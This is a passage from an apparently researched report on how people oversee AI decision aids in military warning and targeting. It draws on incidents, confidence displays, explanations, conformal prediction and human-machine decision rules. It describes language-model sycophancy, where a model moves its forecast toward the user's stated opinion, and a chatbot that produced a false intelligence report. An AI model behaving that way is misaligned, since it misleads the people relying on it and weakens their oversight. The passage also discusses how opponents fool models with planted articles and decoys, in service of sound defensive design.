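The Indian Express says that more experienced analysts caught the error by checking the underlying information, but Keating writes that CNN did not report how anyone discovered it. If the Indian Express is right, the case supports the argument from human approval, although the check came only after the military had begun to act. A ship moves slowly enough to leave time for a second look, the original intelligence was still available, and someone with the skill to read it was free to stop the operation.

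Other gaps make it hard to say how far AI was to blame. CNN could not find out which tool the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial chatbot or a government system. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN also could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, so outsiders can't verify one source's description of the report as "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

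A careless analyst could have made the same mistake without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no figures. Some intelligence officials described growing pressure to produce reports faster, which would leave less time to catch such errors.

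### Which premises fail most often

The table sets the cases against the four premises. It leaves out Lavender, because the two accounts give opposite answers.

| | Time to check | Independent information | Recognising the error | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Enough to decide | At least the base rate | Yes | Yes, at some risk |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Probably short | Correct data on board, according to CSET | No | Yes |
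| Patriot, 2003 | Very short | Unclear | No | Yes, in semi-automatic mode |
| Minab, 2026 | Cut short | Existed, but in the wrong place | No | Unclear |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Just enough | Yes, the original intelligence | Yes, but late | Yes |

The most common failure was not recognising the error, although the evidence needed to do so usually existed. According to CSET, the correct data about Flight 655 were aboard the *Vincennes*. The 2019 note about the school was in a military computer system, and the ship's manifest was available to anyone who asked. The evidence either had not reached the person deciding or had reached them in a form they misread. Lack of time made this worse in at least two of the cases. As in the experiment that gave people 30 seconds to answer, haste may do harm mainly by stopping people who already have doubts from finding a better answer.

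In none of the five cases did the person clearly lack the freedom to refuse. This counts against the argument for relying on human approval, because a rule requiring approval guarantees little except that freedom. It does not give the person time, evidence or skill. But pressure not to refuse is hard to see from outside, and an officer who approved a target because she feared for her career might never tell an investigator.

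Five cases are too few to support precise conclusions, and they became public because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Suppose people review 10,000 machine recommendations, of which 1% are wrong. In 1,000 of the reviews they have no independent information and miss all ten errors. In the other 9,000 they have it and catch 81 of the 90 errors. Reviewers therefore lacked independent information for 53% of the missed errors (10 of 19), but in only 10% of all reviews. Someone who studied only the missed errors would greatly overestimate how often reviewers lack independent information, and would not see the 81 errors that reviewers caught.

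Kahn and colleagues point out that the Army and Navy have used Patriot and Aegis successfully for decades. In that time, crews have made correct engagements and rightly left other aircraft alone, but few of these decisions make the news. Without counting them, nobody can calculate how often human approval works. The accidents are still good evidence that it can fail, and they can help researchers decide what to look for in the routine records.

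These cases are weaker evidence about deception, because nobody has shown that an opponent deceived the machine in any of them. The Soviet alarm was false, the Patriot victims were allies, the airliner was carrying passengers, the school's record was old, and the chatbot misread a manifest. Opponents mattered mainly because fear of them made people hurry. Successful deceptions may be missing from the public record because investigators mistook them for ordinary machine errors, and the opponent would have had no reason to correct the investigators.

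## How the system should state its confidence and evidence

A better screen might have helped in some of these accidents by showing how sure the system was, what it relied on and how that evidence could be wrong. Researchers have tested many such designs. Most change how much people trust the machine's answer, but few make people's decisions more accurate.

### Showing a confidence number

The simplest design shows the machine's confidence as a number next to its answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by having 72 people guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the machine's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated figure for how often the machine was right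 about similar people, such as eight times out of ten.

People who saw the machine's confidence figures followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to follow it slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%. People who did not see the figures followed it about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the figures therefore shifted reliance to the right cases, but the final answers were no more accurate.

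The likely reason is that people and the machine found the same cases hard. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the machine 75%, and people were less accurate than the machine at every level of its confidence. When the machine was unsure, people who rejected its answer relied on their own, which was even less likely to be right. Trusting the machine more when it was sure changed few answers, because most people already agreed with it.

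A confidence display helps only if the user has something better to rely on when the machine's confidence is low. Suppose the machine is right on 95 of 100 easy cases and 65 of 100 hard ones, while an officer is right on 90 and 60. If she follows the machine on the easy cases and her own judgment on the hard ones, she gets 155 right, five fewer than if she had always followed the machine. If separate evidence made her right on 75 of the hard cases, she would get 170 right with the same policy.

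Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also gave half the participants a machine that did not use marital status, the most informative item in the records, and told them so. These participants had a reason to overrule the machine, but they followed it about as often as the others did. That may have been sensible, since leaving out marital status lowered the machine's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. But the study had only nine people in each of its eight experimental conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

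Later research suggests that people often pay little attention to confidence in individual cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and the machine's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they switched to its answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the machine's overall accuracy affected trust much more than its confidence in each prediction. If an opponent saves his deception for an important case, an officer who trusts the system's good record may ignore a drop in its confidence on the night of the attack.

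*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a more encouraging result from medicine, a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnoses more when it included confidence scores. Doctors probably have more knowledge of their own to use than people guessing incomes do, which would fit Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also describes research from 2022 in which people made more accurate decisions when the machine appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence can help when people rely on a machine too little, but it is a bad idea when an officer compares the forecast with a threshold. Suppose she should shelter if the probability of an attack is above 20%. If the true probability is 25% but the display exaggerates the machine's confidence that no attack will come and shows 15%, she will wait when she should shelter. The display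 would also exaggerate the errors that an opponent causes.

### Ranges

A system can also give a range, such as a 10–50% chance of attack. When the officer faces a single decision that she can't postpone, the width of the range usually doesn't matter. If 10% and 50% are equally likely to be right, she should act as if the chance were 30%. The range is more useful for deciding whether to look for more evidence before acting, especially if the system explains what the range depends on.

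In the earlier example, an alarm meant an 8.7% chance of attack without decoys and a 1.6% chance with them, and the missile-warning officer's threshold of about 2% lies between the two. If she sees both figures, she knows her decision depends on whether there are decoys, and she may have other evidence about that. She couldn't tell this from the combined figure of 2.7% alone.

### Sets with guaranteed coverage

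When the system is asked to identify an object, it can list every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction produces such lists, called prediction sets, with a guarantee that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the most common version. Suppose the designers want 90% coverage and have 99 old radar tracks whose identities they know and which were not used to train the model.

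1. For each old track, they subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true identity. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new track, the system lists every identity whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every identity with a probability of at least 15%.

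If the model gives a new track a 55% chance of being a fighter, 30% an airliner, 10% a transport and 5% a drone, the list is "fighter or airliner". The guarantee comes from ranking the new track's score among those of the 99 old tracks. If all 100 tracks are the same kind of case, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

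The technical name for "the same kind of case" is exchangeability, and an opponent can violate it. Suppose he starts flying fighters along an airline route with an airliner's radio codes, and the model gives each one a 97% chance of being an airliner and a 3% chance of being a fighter. The true identity, fighter, has a score of 0.97, which is above the cut-off, so the list for each disguised fighter wrongly contains only "airliner". If one track in five is a disguised fighter, overall coverage falls from 90% to 72%. The officer would get no warning, because a list with one item indicates that the model is sure.

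Even without an opponent, the guarantee holds only on average. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, a system could leave "hostile" off the list for all ten and still list the correct label for more than 90% of the aircraft. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes mistakenly think the guarantee applies to each individual case.

Statisticians have developed remedies, but they are hard to use against an enemy:

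- Separate guarantees for each group of cases need more data, and there may be few records of hostile aircraft.
- Reweighting the old cases requires some knowledge of how the new ones differ.
- Adjusting the cut-off after recent misses works only if someone finds out about the misses, and the opponent's first few deceptions will already have succeeded.

A prediction set also leaves out how likely each item is. "Attack or exercise" could mean a 16% chance of attack or an 80% chance, and an officer with a threshold of 20% needs to know which. The list's usefulness also depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. The expert loses nothing when the list gets longer, but the guesser does much worse. Prediction sets therefore suit an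 officer who has time to check each possibility, for example by calling the aircraft on the radio.

### Wording and length

Language models usually answer in prose, which may give readers a poor idea of the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with people's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, made after they had read the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

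The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

People also overestimated how accurate the models were, at least on multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and people could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

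In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words, the short ones 34, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had 9. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

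People were less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income task, knowing when to doubt the model did little to help people who couldn't find a better answer themselves.

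Hedging every answer doesn't work either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but no more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, experts who were shown the system's uncertainty were less confident in their decisions, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

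Matching the words to the model's confidence has a more basic limit against an opponent, who may fool the model without lowering its confidence. Wording that matched their confidence would have made the errors of KataGo, and of the language models that read planted articles, more convincing. An officer also can't compare "somewhat sure" with a threshold of 2%. The screen should therefore show the probability first and keep the text short.

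### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports the law-school experiment described earlier. Explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, and gave no benefit beyond that of a confidence score. The experiment did not support many designers' hope that explanations let people judge each piece of advice on its merits.

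One reason may be that most explanations give only the case for the machine's answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a language model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even when the answer is wrong.

Later experiments have mostly found little benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the machine's answers and 48.8% after also reading its explanations. Their confidence rose anyway. The study had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics, and they relied on the machine too little, if anything. The researchers had told them that it had been right about 76% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the experiment, they could have gained about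 another 26 points by copying every answer, but the explanations did not persuade them to.

A larger experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the machine's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. Among roughly 200 people, average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and how much people said they relied on the machine did not differ significantly. They felt about a quarter of a point more confident when the machine was more certain. These are questionnaire answers, though, and people may have behaved differently than they reported. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) similarly found that AI advice made people slightly more confident and that explanations added nothing further.

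There are exceptions. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanation quality substantially changed how much the machine's confidence affected people's decisions to switch. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations improve reliance more when they show where and why the machine may fail. This fits the earlier reanalysis of Bansal and colleagues' data, in which most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. People needed help telling which questions those were, and a general argument for the machine's answer doesn't give them that help.

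For the missile-warning officer, a useful explanation might be that the forecast depends on a single radar, which the enemy jammed last week. A list of the signs of an attack is less useful, because a deception would produce the same signs. An opponent who plants an article written to fit the question gives the system both a false report and a persuasive explanation.

### Arguments for both answers

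If explanations mislead because they are one-sided, the system could argue for both sides. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then question a version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and revise their answers. Before the conversation, half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

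The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Each participant had four questions, and the model had answered exactly three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

| | No arguments shown | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Where the average shift would take someone who began at 50% on the model's answer | 83% | 74% |
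| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Across all questions, the two groups' gains in accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%.

People who read both arguments had slightly higher accuracy but worse Brier scores. This can happen because the researchers counted any probability above 50% on the right answer as correct. Someone who drops from 90% to 60% on the right answer is still counted as correct, but her Brier score gets worse. The arguments probably made people less sure of many right answers.

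Whether to show both arguments depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose that showing both raises a person's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the machine is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the machine is right. If the machine is wrong a quarter of the time, overall accuracy doesn't change. It falls by 4 points if the machine is wrong 5% of the time and rises by 5 points if the machine is wrong half the time. An officer could reasonably leave the second argument off the screen in routine cases and call it up when she has reason to suspect deception.

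Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, combined its answers to different questions, or both. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Asking the same thing in several ways can therefore expose a weak answer, but these people had about seven minutes per question. This also works only if the model's answers are inconsistent, and a model that has read five planted articles with the same story may give the same wrong answer every time.

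### Sources and dates

An officer can't judge a forecast from its reasons alone if the evidence behind them is old, repeated or fake. In October 2026, Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, said he expects engineers to get rid of hallucinations eventually but thinks bad data will always be a problem, and that trained people are the best at detecting it, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026). People can detect bad data only if the screen shows them what to check.

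The clearest example is the record behind the Minab strike, which TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports was about ten years out of date. If 3% of military sites changed use every year, a record that was correct ten years ago would have only about a 74% chance of still being correct. The relevant date is when someone last observed the site, because copying an old record into a new database gives it a new date without new evidence.

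It is harder to see when reports repeat the same evidence. Suppose the base rate of an attack is 10%, and three reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3. The chance of an attack is 75% if the reports are independent, but 25% if all three repeat one intercepted message. The officer can't tell these cases apart by counting sources, so the system needs to trace each report to its origin and group those that share one.

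| What the screen should show | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| When someone last observed the fact, as well as the date of the record | Stale evidence, as at Minab |
| The original source of each report | Several reports that repeat one claim |
| Whether the opponent could have faked it, and at what cost | Decoys and planted articles |
| Whether a machine drafted any of it | A chatbot's guess in the form of an intelligence report, as with the Chinese ship |
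| Which sensors were working, and what they did not find | Silence that comes from jamming or concealment |

The officer can't leave this work to the model, because the named source of a planted article made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecasters. The labels can also be false, since an opponent who invents an article can invent a reputable source for it. The third row of the table may be the most valuable because moving a division's fuel and ammunition to the border is expensive even as a bluff, whereas anyone can write an article.

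The system could also recalculate the forecast without each source in turn. If the probability of an attack is 80% with all the evidence and 25% without one news story, the officer knows which story to check. Removing all the easily faked evidence at once would often leave too little for a useful forecast. For example, the AIA Forecaster did worse than a coin toss on current events when it couldn't search the news.

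The argument for these labels is based on past accidents and calculations. Controlled experiments might still show that busy officers ignore the labels, as people have often ignored confidence scores, or that a date and a source make a weak claim look more authoritative.

### When the machine agrees with the user

The way an analyst phrases a request can make the evidence she receives uninformative. Suppose she suspects an attack and asks for 50 reports that support her view. Of the 10,000 reports in the archive, 300 would point to an attack if one were coming, and 200 would if one were not. She will get her 50 either way, so receiving them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives her no reason to change her estimate. She needs the number of reports that point each way and the strongest ones on both sides.

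A capable machine makes this worse, because it can build a better case for whichever side the user chooses. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a language model was assigned an answer to argue for, and the answer was wrong half the time. The stronger the model was, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became. An analyst who asks only for evidence of an attack also assigns the model a side, but she chooses it herself, whereas the experiments chose it at random.

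Checking the machine's answer may not correct misplaced trust in it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. Half of them also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims, but it gave no overall advantage.

Language models may also move towards the user's opinion without being asked to, a tendency known as sycophancy. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO World that the US military knows its AI is susceptible to this. Training may be a cause. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this is why models' explanations are long and overly convincing, since people tend to prefer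 detail. If people also prefer answers that agree with them, the same training would reward agreement, though Steyvers and colleagues did not test this.

Even a small shift in the machine's forecast toward the user's opinion does harm, because she then counts her own opinion twice. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the officer puts the chance of an attack at 70%, and the machine's evidence favors neither outcome. If she mentions her estimate and the machine moves its answer toward hers, to 60%, she will treat that answer as separate evidence and move to about 78%. If an opponent has already misled her, the machine would then reinforce her mistake.

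She can test for this by asking the question twice, once as someone who expects an attack and once as someone who doubts it. If the model forecasts 70% the first time and 40% the second from the same reports, and the gap persists when she repeats the test, most of it comes from her wording. In normal use, she should ask the question neutrally, without giving her opinion. This complicates the human-aligned calibration described earlier, which requires the system to know how confident she is. A fixed statistical correction derived from past outcomes can safely use her stated confidence, but the language model that reads the evidence should not see it.

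## How to arrange the decision between people and machine

Even with a well-designed screen, a person and a machine together often do worse than the better of the two alone. The result may depend on which one judges first, what information each has, and who decides when they disagree.

### Pairs against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the machine each did alone and how well they did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

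People working with a machine did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The size of this loss varied a great deal with the task and the partners.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
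| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Machine better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the machine | +0.46 |

Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people had the same kind of help with different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people and machine together 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

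If the person always keeps an answer that she and the machine share, the pair beats the machine only if she corrects more of its errors than she creates by overruling it when it is right. On the birds, her corrections exceeded her mistaken overrulings by 17 points, and on the hotel reviews they fell short by 4. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse such conditions and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They found a "dominance trap", in which a machine's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. They also found that pairs could outperform both the person and the machine working alone, despite automation bias, as long as the two tended to make different errors.

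The 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as Recchia and colleagues point out, but its 2026 update found the loss again. The update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost all new to the review. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but among the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

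Those 171 results are fewer than one in ten of the total and may not be typical. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update is still good evidence that the problem persists with newer AI.

The update also found that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is an association across very different experiments, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2024 review found only three experiments designed with such a division, and their average gain was too uncertain to rule out a loss. A warning centre could try dividing the work by having the machine count and track objects while the officer judges whether the enemy could have staged them.

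According to the update, the AI's help also raised people's performance further above their unaided level when the AI explained its answers. This is compatible with the earlier doubts about explanations, because if the machine is more accurate than the person, anything that makes her follow it more often will raise her score, even if she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

These findings don't mean that the officer should simply hand the decision to the better partner. The researchers knew which partner was better because they had scored both, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards slightly overstates how good the winner is. Nobody has such scores for missile attacks, and an opponent who learned that only one partner mattered could concentrate on deceiving that one. The reviews do show that adding a person to a machine is not a safeguard in itself, and in more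 than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the machine's answer first may start from it and never form a view of her own. One remedy is to make her commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient, with the last three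 designs pooled.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those cases. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, so this 19-point gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so extra mistakes when the AI was right must have lowered it by roughly 5 points. Like arguments for both answers, the designs help most when the machine is often wrong, which is when an opponent is succeeding.

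The experiment can't isolate the effect of deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so a 30-second wait may work just as well. But they cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation after deciding on their own.

The designs also had drawbacks. People found them more complex than advice shown immediately, and tended to prefer and trust the systems with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors. An armed force could impose an unpopular procedure, but officers who resent it may type in a careless first answer. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share who correctly chose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be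 due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. This is discouraging because the task is closer to threat assessment than choosing ingredients is. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A procedure that requires checks should therefore make them easy, for example by putting the original radar image one click away. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance, which is a serious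 risk for someone who has only minutes to decide.

Even so, the duty officer should record her own estimate before she sees the machine's forecast. Typing "20%" takes a few seconds and leaves a record of how far the forecast moved her. It also gives her agreement with the machine some value as evidence, because if she had already seen its answer, she might only be repeating it.

### A second person to settle disagreements

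The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple rule for using separate judgements. One person and the machine each give a yes/no answer without seeing the other's. If the answers match, that is the decision. If they differ, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues calculate how accurate the rule is when errors are independent. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, then

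accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*).

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 75%. In 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine are both right in 525 and both wrong in 75. They disagree in the other 400, which the second person decides, getting 280 right. The rule is right in 805 cases, or 80.5%, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It also needs an average of 1.4 people per decision, compared with 2.4 for a majority vote that calls on the third person only when the first two disagree.

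Berger and colleagues then tried the rule on six existing sets of human and machine judgements. Two of these were about world events.

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111 online workers who had seen no model forecast | 500 members of the public |
| Machine | Statistical models of past data | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gain over a three-person vote | 10.4 percentage points | 4.5 percentage points |
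| Compared with the machine alone | Less accurate | Less accurate |

The rule beat the three-person vote on all six datasets, which also covered skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. It beat votes among 15 people too, but it was less accurate than the machine alone on every dataset. The formula's 80.5% is above the machine's 75%, but the formula assumes independent errors. In most of the datasets, people tended to make the same errors, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake. The rule beats both the machine and a human vote only when people and machine are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too similar.

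This arrangement therefore suits an organisation that insists on a person approving every decision, but it does not improve on a machine that is much better than the people. The gap between people and machines may have grown, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the best forecasting systems are now far stronger. The results also come from recombining answers that people had already given, whereas in a real warning centre the second person would know that the first two answers differed and might guess which came from the machine.

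The rule can allow for one kind of mistake being worse than the other, because the organisation chooses the probability above which the machine's forecast counts as a "yes". If that threshold is so low that every forecast counts as a "yes", only one of the two people has to say "yes". If it is so high that no forecast does, both people have to.

The officer at the forward base should shelter her people whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%, so a machine forecast above 20% should count as a vote to shelter. The two people voting with the machine should also vote on whether to shelter, not on whether they expect an attack. Otherwise, if all three put the chance of an attack at 30%, both people will answer "no attack" and outvote the machine, even though 30% is high enough to justify sheltering. Berger and colleagues converted human forecasts into yes-or-no answers at a 50% threshold,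 which would cause this problem here.

### When a deception fools both

In the example with accuracies of 70% and 75%, the first person and the machine agree in 600 of 1,000 cases and are right in 525 of those, or 87.5%. When they agree, a commander might therefore reasonably act without asking anyone else.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases an opponent stages a deception that fools them both. They agree on the wrong answer in those 100 cases. In the other 900, they agree 540 times and are right in about 473 of those. When they agree, they are now right in about 473 of 640 cases, or 74%, and the whole rule is right only about 72% of the time.

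The second person can't help, because under the rule that person never sees the 100 cases in which the deception worked. Independence doesn't help either if it means only that the judges haven't heard each other's answers, because two officers who have never met can both mistake the inflatable tanks in the same photograph for real ones.

The first person needs evidence from a source the opponent has not tampered with. If she has it and is still right 70% of the time, she will disagree with the machine in 70 of the 100 cases. But the second person then decides, and will side with the machine if also deceived. The table shows how often the rule is right in each situation.

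| Who has evidence that the deception does not affect | Right when the first person and the machine agree | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person | 74% | 72% |
| Only the second person | 74% | 72% |
| Only the first person | 83% | 72% |
| Both people | 83% | 77% |

Separate evidence raises overall accuracy only if each of the two people has some. A second judge therefore needs different evidence as well as independence, whether they check the machine or break a tie. For example, one officer might work from intercepted messages and another from a source on the ground, while the machine analyzes satellite images.

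For serious decisions, a commander could also ask someone with separate evidence to judge the case even when the first person and the machine agree. Checking only a random sample of agreements would take less work but would be slow to reveal a deception. In this example, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time would disagree with 35% of agreements without the deception and about 40% with it. The commander would need roughly 300 checks to tell that difference from chance.

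### Training, test errors, records and delay

Organisations also use, or could use, several practices that don't change who decides. The evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests.

| Practice | Closest test so far | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A half-hour course made forecasters more accurate | Whether it changed how they relied on models |
| Planted test errors | One visible error made people less likely to follow a false nuclear warning | Whether they would still follow a true one |
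| Logged forecasts with feedback | Feedback and rewards together made people better at overruling a chatbot | What feedback does alone, or when it is rare |
| Slower review of irreversible acts | None direct, though a 30-second limit left doubters less able to find the right answer | Whether extra time improves real decisions |

A proper test of training would randomly assign officers to a course and then measure how often they followed right and wrong advice, which the West Point study did not do.

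Supervisors could plant errors to keep people checking a reliable aid, much as airports sometimes show security staff images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. In the earlier example, a check took 1 unit of effort and caught 95% of errors, each of which would do 50 units of harm, so checking is worthwhile only if more than about 2.1% of recommendations are wrong. If the aid is wrong only 1% of the time, supervisors can keep an operator checking by planting another 12 errors per 1,000 recommendations and penalising her as heavily for missing a planted error as for missing a real one.

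Planting errors raises the cost of 1,000 recommendations from 500 to about 1,025 in ordinary times, but lowers it from 5,000 to 1,250 if an opponent pushes the error rate up to 10%. It is therefore worthwhile if an opponent is likely to do this in more than about one batch in eight. Where deception is less likely, supervisors could plant errors only among the recommendations that would do the most harm if wrong.

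The tests should include real dangers that the machine has missed and true alarms that look doubtful. An officer who sees only planted false alarms will learn to dismiss alarms. Test data can also cause accidents. In November 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked to officers like a large Soviet missile attack. Anyone who plants errors in a live system needs a reliable way to withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

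A log of forecasts, first estimates and outcomes takes little effort to keep. Since real attacks are rare, it could also cover more frequent events, such as test launches and military exercises. Those entries would show whether she reads the evidence well, but not how she would do against an enemy trying to fool her.

Slower review is mainly a recommendation, supported by a few incidents such as the last-minute second look at the Chinese ship. The right delay depends on the target and on whether the act can be undone. Planners lose little by checking a building again, because it will still be there tomorrow, but an incoming missile may land before a review is over. The duty officer can alert the crews at once, because she can stand them down later, and leave any decision about retaliation to a slower process.

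Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that allied governments should agree now which judgements must stay human, before they fully integrate AI into targeting. He points to British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Even an accurate forecast that a target is hostile doesn't settle whether a strike would be wise, because a strike on a correctly identified commander might still split a coalition or lose local support.

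### Official rules

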